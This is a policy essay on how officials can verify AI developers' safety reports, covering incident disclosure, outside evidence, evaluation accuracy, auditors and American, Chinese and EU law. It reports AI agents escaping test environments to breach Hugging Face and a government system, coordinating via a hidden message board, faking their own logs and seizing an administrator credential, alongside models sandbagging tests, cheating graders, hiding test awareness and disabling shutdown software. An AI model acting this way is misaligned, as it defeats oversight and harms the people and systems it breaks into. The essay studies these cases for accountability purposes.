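OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The 84-day delay therefore included at least 44 days in which OpenAI did not know what its model had done, followed by 10 to 40 days in which it knew but had not told the victim.

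Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting, but that it should have reported sooner, even with partial information. His explanation is plausible, since a company that reports every odd log entry as a breach will raise many false alarms. But a company can use the same explanation to justify a delay of any length, and a victim that does not know about the delay cannot object to it.

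OpenAI's public account also seems to have been less complete than its private one. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said in September that the model had written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted at the time that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. In its original email, which was among documents tabled in November and is quoted by Information Age, OpenAI mentioned a test file that the model had written to the server. The file may have been harmless, but foreign readers who relied on OpenAI's public statement would not have learned that the model had altered a government system as well as read from it.

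On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the earliest of these tests to April. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems ran it.

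Google was less forthcoming. It confirmed an incident from a test in May only in September, after a press report.

Anthropic comes out best in this comparison, but its announcement is not clear evidence of a habit of openness. It came two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in, when companies could expect journalists and other victims to search their records, so Anthropic may have expected the news to come out anyway. No one outside the company could tell whether its list of three was complete. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, later told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites. That careful statement leaves open the possibility of cases the company did not search for.

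Finding past incidents can require a large and expensive search. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised chips, at more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The review goes back only to November 2025, so it will not find earlier incidents. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and could leave serious incidents out of its report while sincerely believing it had none.

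All three companies are American, but this does not show that American models cause more incidents. Reuters has also reported that, in tests, Chinese agents deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures. Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents outside the laboratory, found fewer, or disclosed fewer. If rival governments simply count the incidents each company announces, they will penalise the companies that look hardest and report most.

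### Traces outside the company

An official who cannot rely on a company's own report can look elsewhere for evidence of what it leaves out. The table gives a rough judgment of which kinds of evidence could reveal which omissions.

| What the company left out | Behaviour of the product | Staff accounts | Victims' logs | Computing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran a test | No | Yes | No | No |
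| It hid a bad test result | Shows the ability, not the hidden result | Yes | No | No |
| It released an untested variant | Shows that the variant differs | Yes | No | No, but the weights may show its origin |
| It uses an unreleased model | No | Yes | Only if the model reaches outside systems | Yes, if someone can observe a large training run |
| Its model caused an incident | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the victim looks | Rarely |

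*Product behaviour.* Anyone can test a public product for dangers that a company's report leaves out. DeepSeek published a figure showing that users could get around its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models, and said that a "risk control system" solved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project then tried the chatbot on DeepSeek's own website, where this system was presumably running. In about five minutes they obtained what they described as accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* This is good evidence against DeepSeek's claim, but it does not show whether DeepSeek had failed to test the protected version or had tested it and withheld the result. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering figure.

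Employees are the only source that can in principle reveal every kind of omission. They know which tests the company ran, and sometimes why it dropped one. But the source who said that DeepSeek had tested for frontier risks was anonymous, and outsiders could not check the claim. Employees also take risks when they talk, and many have little protection. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found major gaps in governance, including whistleblowing policies, at xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. An employee who passes company secrets to a foreign government may also be committing a crime at home.

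A model that breaks into someone else's computer usually leaves a record in the victim's logs, which the developer cannot edit. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face noticed and announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, apparently noticed nothing. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. A rival government can improve its chances of noticing a break-in by monitoring its own networks well, but it will see only attacks on systems in its own country unless victims elsewhere share what they find.

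*Computing use.* Training a large model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months, which is hard to hide from whoever runs the data centre. The finished weights can also carry traces of the hardware. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the type of chip affects their pattern. Will DePue recovered remnants of these numbers from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them (*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs, November 2026). Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China.

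The evidence looks strong because the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it, and the best match for each of the six models was far better than chance would produce. The method does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, and it shows more directly which chip started the model than which chip trained it.

The same method can help identify untested variants. DePue found that Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same random numbers as Kimi K3, so he suspects it is K3 with further training. He also found that Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, used weights from the company's older generation of models. An official who knows which models are related can ask whether Moonshot tested each of them or only the first.

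Monitoring a data centre's computing use from outside will not reveal a skipped safety test, because most such tests use too little computing. DePue estimates that the largest of the Chinese clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, while Japan's institute spent $679 on usage fees to run one hacking test.

Some of these traces may also become rarer. Chinese developers have trained many models in data centres in South-East Asia, where American officials might persuade the operators to share records. The United States restricted such offshore training on 16 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying*. If Chinese companies respond by moving more of their training home, American officials will find that training harder to observe.

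The Chinese government may also reduce what foreigners can examine. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its export control list and required companies to register exports of them in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear what would count as exporting an AI model. If the final rules discourage companies from publishing weights, foreigners will no longer be able to repeat tests or examine the hardware traces that DePue used.

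Even with all these traces, outsiders would still miss some omissions. Suppose a company tests an internal model, finds that it can design a dangerous virus, keeps the result secret and continues to use the model in its own laboratory. No customer can query the model, no outside victim has a log, and the test used too little computing power for anyone to notice. A rival government might learn that the company had trained something large, but it could learn what the test had found only from an employee or the company's own records.

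## Accuracy: when the test misleads the developer too

An honest and complete report can still be wrong, as in the virus test described earlier, where a university group got a much higher score than the company had. An official who treated that gap as proof of bad faith would wrongly accuse people whom the test had also misled.

Tests mislead developers in two main ways. Weak elicitation produces a score that understates what the model can do. With evaluation awareness, a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. This can distort both kinds of test that O'Brien distinguishes in *Evaluation Awareness*: capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do, such as resisting shutdown or misleading users.

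### Weak elicitation

A fair score on a capability test is a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because someone who gives the model more help may get more out of it. The simplest kind of help is repeated attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a developer that allows one attempt per task will report about 10%. A criminal who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

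Safety training can also hide a model's abilities, because a test may count a refusal as a wrong answer. Concordia AI searched its test logs for such refusals in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for. Safety scores also depend on how hard testers try to get past the safeguards. When Concordia used attacks that adapted to the model's defences, the scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. A developer that tried only plain requests could report much higher scores in good faith.

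Japan's AI Safety Institute caught the faulty settings in its first hacking test of GLM-5.3 because the model had scored lower than its predecessor. A developer hoping for a low score would have had less reason to look for a mistake, and might have believed and published the first result.

Cheating makes a model's ability hard to measure even when testers notice the cheating. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not consider them robust.

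In a simpler, invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 40 fairly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. It scores 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the testers discard those runs. If the danger threshold is 50%, the scoring method determines whether the model exceeds it. None of the three methods is obviously right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task fairly. A company could honestly publish any of these scores, but readers need to know how it treated cheating.

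### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models, including OpenAI's o3, against deception. The rate of deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this evaluation awareness itself reduced deception. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests, and OpenAI could not tell how much.

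O'Brien describes a more extreme case from the same year. Researchers planted a note in o3's chemistry test warning that they would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score. The researchers designed the test to provoke this, so the result shows that a model can hide an ability, but it doesn't measure how often models do so in ordinary tests.

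Developers may be making their own tests less reliable without meaning to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes further work by Apollo and OpenAI on how models reason about grading and oversight. OpenAI reported that this reasoning became more common during some of the training meant to improve the models' abilities.

Chinese researchers have noticed similar reasoning in GLM-5.3, though only in about one or two of every 1,000 tests, according to RIA Novosti's *Китайские ученые предупредили об опасности проверки безопасности ИИ-модели* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. In one faulty test, the model could have passed without the right answer but gave it anyway, to avoid harming later versions of itself. That is good behaviour, but the model might not repeat it where its reasoning makes no connection to future training.

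Newer measurements have found evaluation awareness in both countries' models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, tested several models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. OpenAI's researchers counted how often models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures.

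| Model | Country | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | US | Recognising the scenario and adjusting to it (Neo Research) | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Same | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | China | Same | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Same | 17% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | US | Audit transcripts in which awareness affected a choice (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Six OpenAI models | US | Mentioning a test in written reasoning (OpenAI) | 57.0% to 83.7% in tests, 4.6% to 23.5% in real use |

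Only the four Neo Research figures can be compared with one another. DeepSeek's is the lowest, but it deserves little credit for this because the researchers attribute the result to V4 Pro's weaker reasoning. The model often recognised that the scenario was fictional but did not consistently act on this. *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) reports that, in November 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also found that leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, could recognise safety tests.

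Reading a model's reasoning probably misses many cases of test awareness. O'Brien reports that when UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A developer that relied on what the models wrote would have thought test awareness was declining.

Readers still can't tell from these rates how far to adjust a safety score. Anthropic reports that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

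How much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested seems to vary between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a task on which Anthropic's models tend to cheat, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer relying on an obvious test would get Fable 5.1's cheating rate roughly right but badly underestimate Fable 5.2's.

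OpenAI found the opposite effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose did. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

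This finding is convenient for OpenAI because it suggests that its models are safer in use than in tests, and outsiders cannot check it without OpenAI's customer logs. The researchers also caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. But if they are right, evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, so officials should not automatically discount every good score.

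More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, another study by OpenAI researchers, found that models identified simulated deployment as a test about as rarely as they mistook real use for one. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did. But the simulations are built from private customer conversations, so a rival cannot repeat them.

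Better tests may also go out of date quickly. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that evaluation awareness can lead it to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. It also warned that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, Infobae reports. Dong (2026) sensibly concludes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that a one-off certificate is not enough and that checks have to continue after release.

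### DeepSeek and the shutdown tests

The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through DeepSeek's public interface in October 2026. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests in which it was warned of imminent shutdown, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The figure was 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun also found that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems on several safety tests.

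Fangcun's researchers thought the model's tendency to finish a job could override caution. If so, a customer could prevent most of these failures by adding one sentence to the instructions. But the sentence may also have made the purpose of the test obvious. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so its behaviour might not match normal use. This applies to both the 39% and the 2%, and the true rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than either.

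If DeepSeek had run only the test with the explicit instruction, it could have published the 2% result honestly and completely. A rival that repeated the test would have got about 2% too. But a customer who left out that instruction might have seen the agent disable its shutdown software far more often.

Concordia got similar results for a different DeepSeek model, V4 Pro 0813, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without added safeguards and in 12% with them. The near match between 39% and 40% may be a coincidence, since the models and tests differed. Concordia also saw frequent evaluation awareness on its shutdown test and advised caution in interpreting the results. Even if both of Concordia's figures are accurate, the 12% rate does not apply to people who run the downloaded weights without the safeguards.

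Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Global Times that the findings illustrate problems common to the industry, not specific to DeepSeek. The American evidence supports him on evaluation awareness, but it does not show that American models would disable shutdown software as often in the same tests.

### When events contradict a reassuring report

If a company reports no shutdown failures in 100 tests and its model later resists shutdown at a hospital, an official should first check whether the two facts conflict. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests (0.97¹⁰⁰). These tests cannot rule out a rate of around 3%, which would mean about 300 failures in 10,000 real shutdowns. The hospital may also have been using a modified copy of the model.

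If the report was wrong, the chance that the company lied depends on how accurate the test was. The table uses the earlier example of 100 dangerous models, whose developers misreport half of the bad results they get.

| Dangerous models the test misses | Honest but wrong reports | Dishonest reports | Chance that a wrong report is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 82% |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 33% |
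| 90 | 90 | 5 | 5% |

Developers misreport bad results at the same rate in every row. A poor test gives them fewer bad results to lie about, so most wrong reports are honest mistakes. An official who thinks a rival company's tests are weak should therefore be slower to accuse it of lying, but put less faith in its next good report.

Some honest mistakes are careless, while others would have been hard for anyone to avoid. The following evidence would help distinguish between deception, carelessness and an unreliable test.

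| Evidence | Deception | Carelessness | Unreliable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records from before the report | Contradict the published result | Match it, but show shortcuts such as unread logs | Match it, and show a serious effort |
| The original test, repeated on the same model | Gives a clearly worse result if the company altered the score | Gives a similar result | Gives a similar result |
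| Other testers at the time | May have found the danger | Found it with standard methods | Missed it too |
| Staff before release | Knew of the danger | Ignored doubts or never checked | Looked for likely errors and found none |
| Limits stated in the report | Conceal what the company knew | Leave out obvious problems | Include the known weaknesses |

A company's reaction afterwards is weaker evidence, because even an honest company may refuse to hand over its records for fear of lawsuits or losing trade secrets. Repeated mistakes that all make the models look safer are not conclusive either, because weak elicitation produces the same pattern.

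The hardest case is a company that chooses a weak test because it suspects its model would fail a strong one. Its records would contain no false score, and repeating the test would give the published result. An official would need evidence of the motive, such as a message in which staff rejected a better test because the model might fail it.

What counts as careless also changes as testing improves. In 2025, when Anthropic called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature", a developer could reasonably have missed the effects of evaluation awareness. After the findings of 2026, a developer in either country has much less excuse for publishing a shutdown test without checking for evaluation awareness.

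The reason a report is inaccurate determines which other reports the official should doubt. If the company lied, the official should doubt everything it publishes. If the company was careless, the official should doubt its other tests, though it may still have reported the scores it actually got. If the test itself is unreliable, the official should doubt every report that uses it, including those from the official's own country.

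An official who can repeat the test can rule out an altered score, but still cannot see the company's records from before the release. Those records are the best evidence of whether the company was careless.

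## Auditors, public institutes and domestic law as guarantors

An outside researcher, auditor, regulator or court can sometimes see a company's internal records that a foreign official cannot, and could then vouch for the company's report. The official would have to trust this guarantor instead of the company. Whether that is easier depends on what the guarantor can see, who chooses and pays it, and what happens to a company that lies to it.

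### Three accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Agents running on the two models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI published its own on 26 August. Two American non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) at OpenAI's invitation, and it came out the same day as OpenAI's account.

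OpenAI admitted that agents had been leaving each other notes since May in Artifactory, an internal store from which they fetched software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, agents overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. It also admitted that it noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

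Admissions like these are easier to believe than reassurances, but OpenAI still chose which ones to make. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI's report also included no code, whereas Hugging Face published code and evidence from its own systems.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from the records of about 1,300 agents, including the models' written reasoning, and from a copy of the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

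The outsiders' main contribution was to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents thought it might host solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers they had got by cheating. The two explanations overlap. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model did this sorting, and nobody checked it closely. Still, a model that tries to hide its cheating is a more serious safety problem than one that only looks for answers.

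Some agents also practised falsifying their own records. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. This is a problem for auditors in general, because a company could in good faith hand over logs that the model had already altered.

METR also checked for omissions. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

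### What the outsiders could not check

METR has set out what access an independent investigator should have after an incident, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR got only part of that access at OpenAI.

| Access METR says investigators need | What METR and Redwood had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the hacking |
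| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. The agents later attacked OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems, and that a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra created a new administrator credential for itself. METR did not examine this attack, the notes in May, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was OpenAI's own adviser.

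The outsiders therefore checked the agents' actions and hardly looked at the company's. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next system card would care more about how the company behaved. The best evidence of that is the missed alert of 27 June, and OpenAI is the only source for it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes the removal. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and found that it was often unreliable.

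METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices. A rival could fairly conclude that an investigator who depends on future invitations will soften its criticism. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies refused.

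The agreement provided no obvious penalty if OpenAI gave METR false records. But forging over a thousand long transcripts that matched tens of thousands of messages would have been very hard. The transcripts also agree with evidence OpenAI did not control. They show the agents losing access on 13 July, which is when Hugging Face says it cut them off. A sceptical official should give most weight to points where a company's records match those of its victim.

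### Evaluators inside and outside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could help make the reporting of tests more complete, because they could see a test before the company knew whether it would like the result. METR, by contrast, arrived after the event and had to ask for each set of records.

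The promises will have little credibility abroad unless the evaluators can publish a bad finding without permission and the company cannot dismiss them for it. A Chinese official would also have reason to doubt the evaluators if they were all Americans who wanted to work at these companies later, even if they did the job well.

Fangcun AI, whose shutdown tests of DeepSeek's model produced some unflattering results, took the opposite approach. The Straits Times reports that it accepted no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. According to the newspaper, the tests ran from 4 to 25 October. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October, so the earliest tests were presumably of the older models that Fangcun used for comparison. DeepSeek could not edit Fangcun's findings or punish it by withdrawing access, since any customer can use the public service. But Fangcun could not see DeepSeek's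 internal tests, so it could not say whether DeepSeek had reported them honestly. An American official might add that a Beijing group still depends on the goodwill of the Chinese authorities.

Other industries have found ways to give auditors access without making them depend on the company they inspect. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, though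 far fewer people can audit a frontier model than can measure factory emissions.

### American state law

The pledges carry no penalties, but three American states have passed laws that do. New York's is called the RAISE Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
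| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The information on the Illinois penalties comes from *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

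*California SB 53* (2025) turns parts of the Seoul pledge into law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, a deadline that neither pledge sets. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full document for five years.

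SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. In the virus test example, a company that saw its model score 64 and published 31 would break this rule, but one that got 31 from a careful test would not. A company that got 31 because nobody had read the logs could break the law through carelessness even if it believed the figure, since it would also have to show that its statement was reasonable.

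But the penalties are small. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company subject to the strictest duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If a company has a 45% chance of being caught, as in the earlier example of a rival checking 5 results out of 20, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $450,000, so a lie worth more than that is still profitable. The publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Only California's attorney general can sue, and an official in Beijing who sees no lawsuits cannot tell whether the companies are honest or the attorney general lacks the time to bring cases.

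Foreign readers learn even less from incident reports. SB 53 counts an incident as critical if, for example, a loss of control injures someone, or a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face agents injured nobody. Their attempts to falsify records might meet the second criterion, but OpenAI could dispute whether they raised the risk materially. Any report a company files is exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 California will publish only an anonymized yearly summary.

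A Chinese official should give these laws some credit because Washington does not control them. California's attorney general answers to the state's voters and can sue a company that the president favours. But the federal government could take this power away. A policy framework proposed by the White House (2026) would override state AI laws, although it had not become law by July.

None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. In practice, the revenue threshold leaves out smaller Chinese developers, and a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

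### What an Illinois audit would add

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes and other material reasonably needed for the audit.

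The auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which must name everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The company can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make the auditor's work hard to check later. The state receives the redacted report too, so Illinois officials may know little more than a foreign reader does. The developer also still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor may worry about losing the contract next year.

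An audit of this kind can catch a company that misreports its results, but not necessarily one that uses a poor test. In the earlier example, 95 safe models and 55 dangerous ones had passing reports, so a pass meant a 63% chance that the model was safe. Developers had lied about 45 of the 55, and the test had missed the other 10. If auditors catch 80% of the lies, 9 false reports get through, and the chance rises to 83% (95 out of 114). A suspicious rival who thinks they catch only 20% would put the chance at 67%. Even if auditors caught every lie, it would rise only to 90%, because the 10 dangerous models that the test missed would still pass.

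### The federal government as guarantor

CAISI and other federal testers can see more than a private auditor, but a Chinese official has more reason to doubt them. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a June 2026 order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The government kept the rules for this voluntary review confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish them.

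If even American advocacy groups cannot read the rules, a Chinese official has no way to know which tests a model has passed. The US government could also have reasons to hide a bad result. It might, for example, want to use a model that is good at hacking. CAISI's published tests of Chinese models are easier to trust because anyone can repeat some of them.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If the companies appoint auditors, the audits could start before the Illinois requirement begins. So far the accord gives foreign readers only another promise, and its value to them will depend on whether the auditors publish anything.

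A public institute in a third country may be a better guarantor, since it has less at stake. When Japan's institute got nearly the same hacking score for GLM-5.3 as Z.ai had reported, American officials had good reason to believe Z.ai. Chinese officials would be less persuaded if the Japanese or British institute confirmed OpenAI's score for one of its models, because both countries are American allies. Singapore might suit both sides better, but its testers would still need OpenAI's permission to examine an unreleased model.

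### Chinese law

The Chinese government imposes many safeguards rather than relying on companies to volunteer them, which Mint calls a fundamental difference from the United States. Since August 2023, public chatbots have required a filing that includes a security assessment.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out the main tests in a 2024 technical document that has since become a national standard. The company, or a firm it hires, samples at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination, and breaches of commercial secrecy and privacy. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of improper questions and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones.

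These thresholds are more precise than anything in the American laws, which let each company set its own. But they concern what a chatbot says to the public, not what the model can do. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a dangerous model used only inside a laboratory.

Provincial regulators check the filing and can test the service themselves before passing it to the national regulator. A company caught submitting false results risks losing permission to operate, a heavier penalty than a $1 million fine for a business with mainly Chinese customers. The regulator publishes the names of services that have passed, but not their scores. An American official can therefore learn that DeepSeek's chatbot passed, but not how easily or after how many attempts. The official may also suspect that regulators would keep quiet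 about a dangerous ability in a model that the Chinese government regards as a national success, just as a Chinese official might suspect the US government of doing the same.

China covers the larger dangers in a separate document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Version 1.0 (2024) already mentioned AI that helps with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, copies itself, or tries to seize control from humans. It recommended that systems above a computing-power threshold be registered and that developers disclose their systems' abilities and risks. Neither that version nor the September 2026 update is binding.

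If Chinese regulators added dangerous capabilities to the filing tests, they would have a compulsory system for testing them, with staff and procedures already in place. The US federal government has only its voluntary review. But foreigners would gain little from the Chinese tests unless the regulators also published the results.

### The European Union

Chinese and American companies both want to sell in Europe, where neither government makes the rules. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act probably covers more Chinese models than California's law does. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they release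 the weights.

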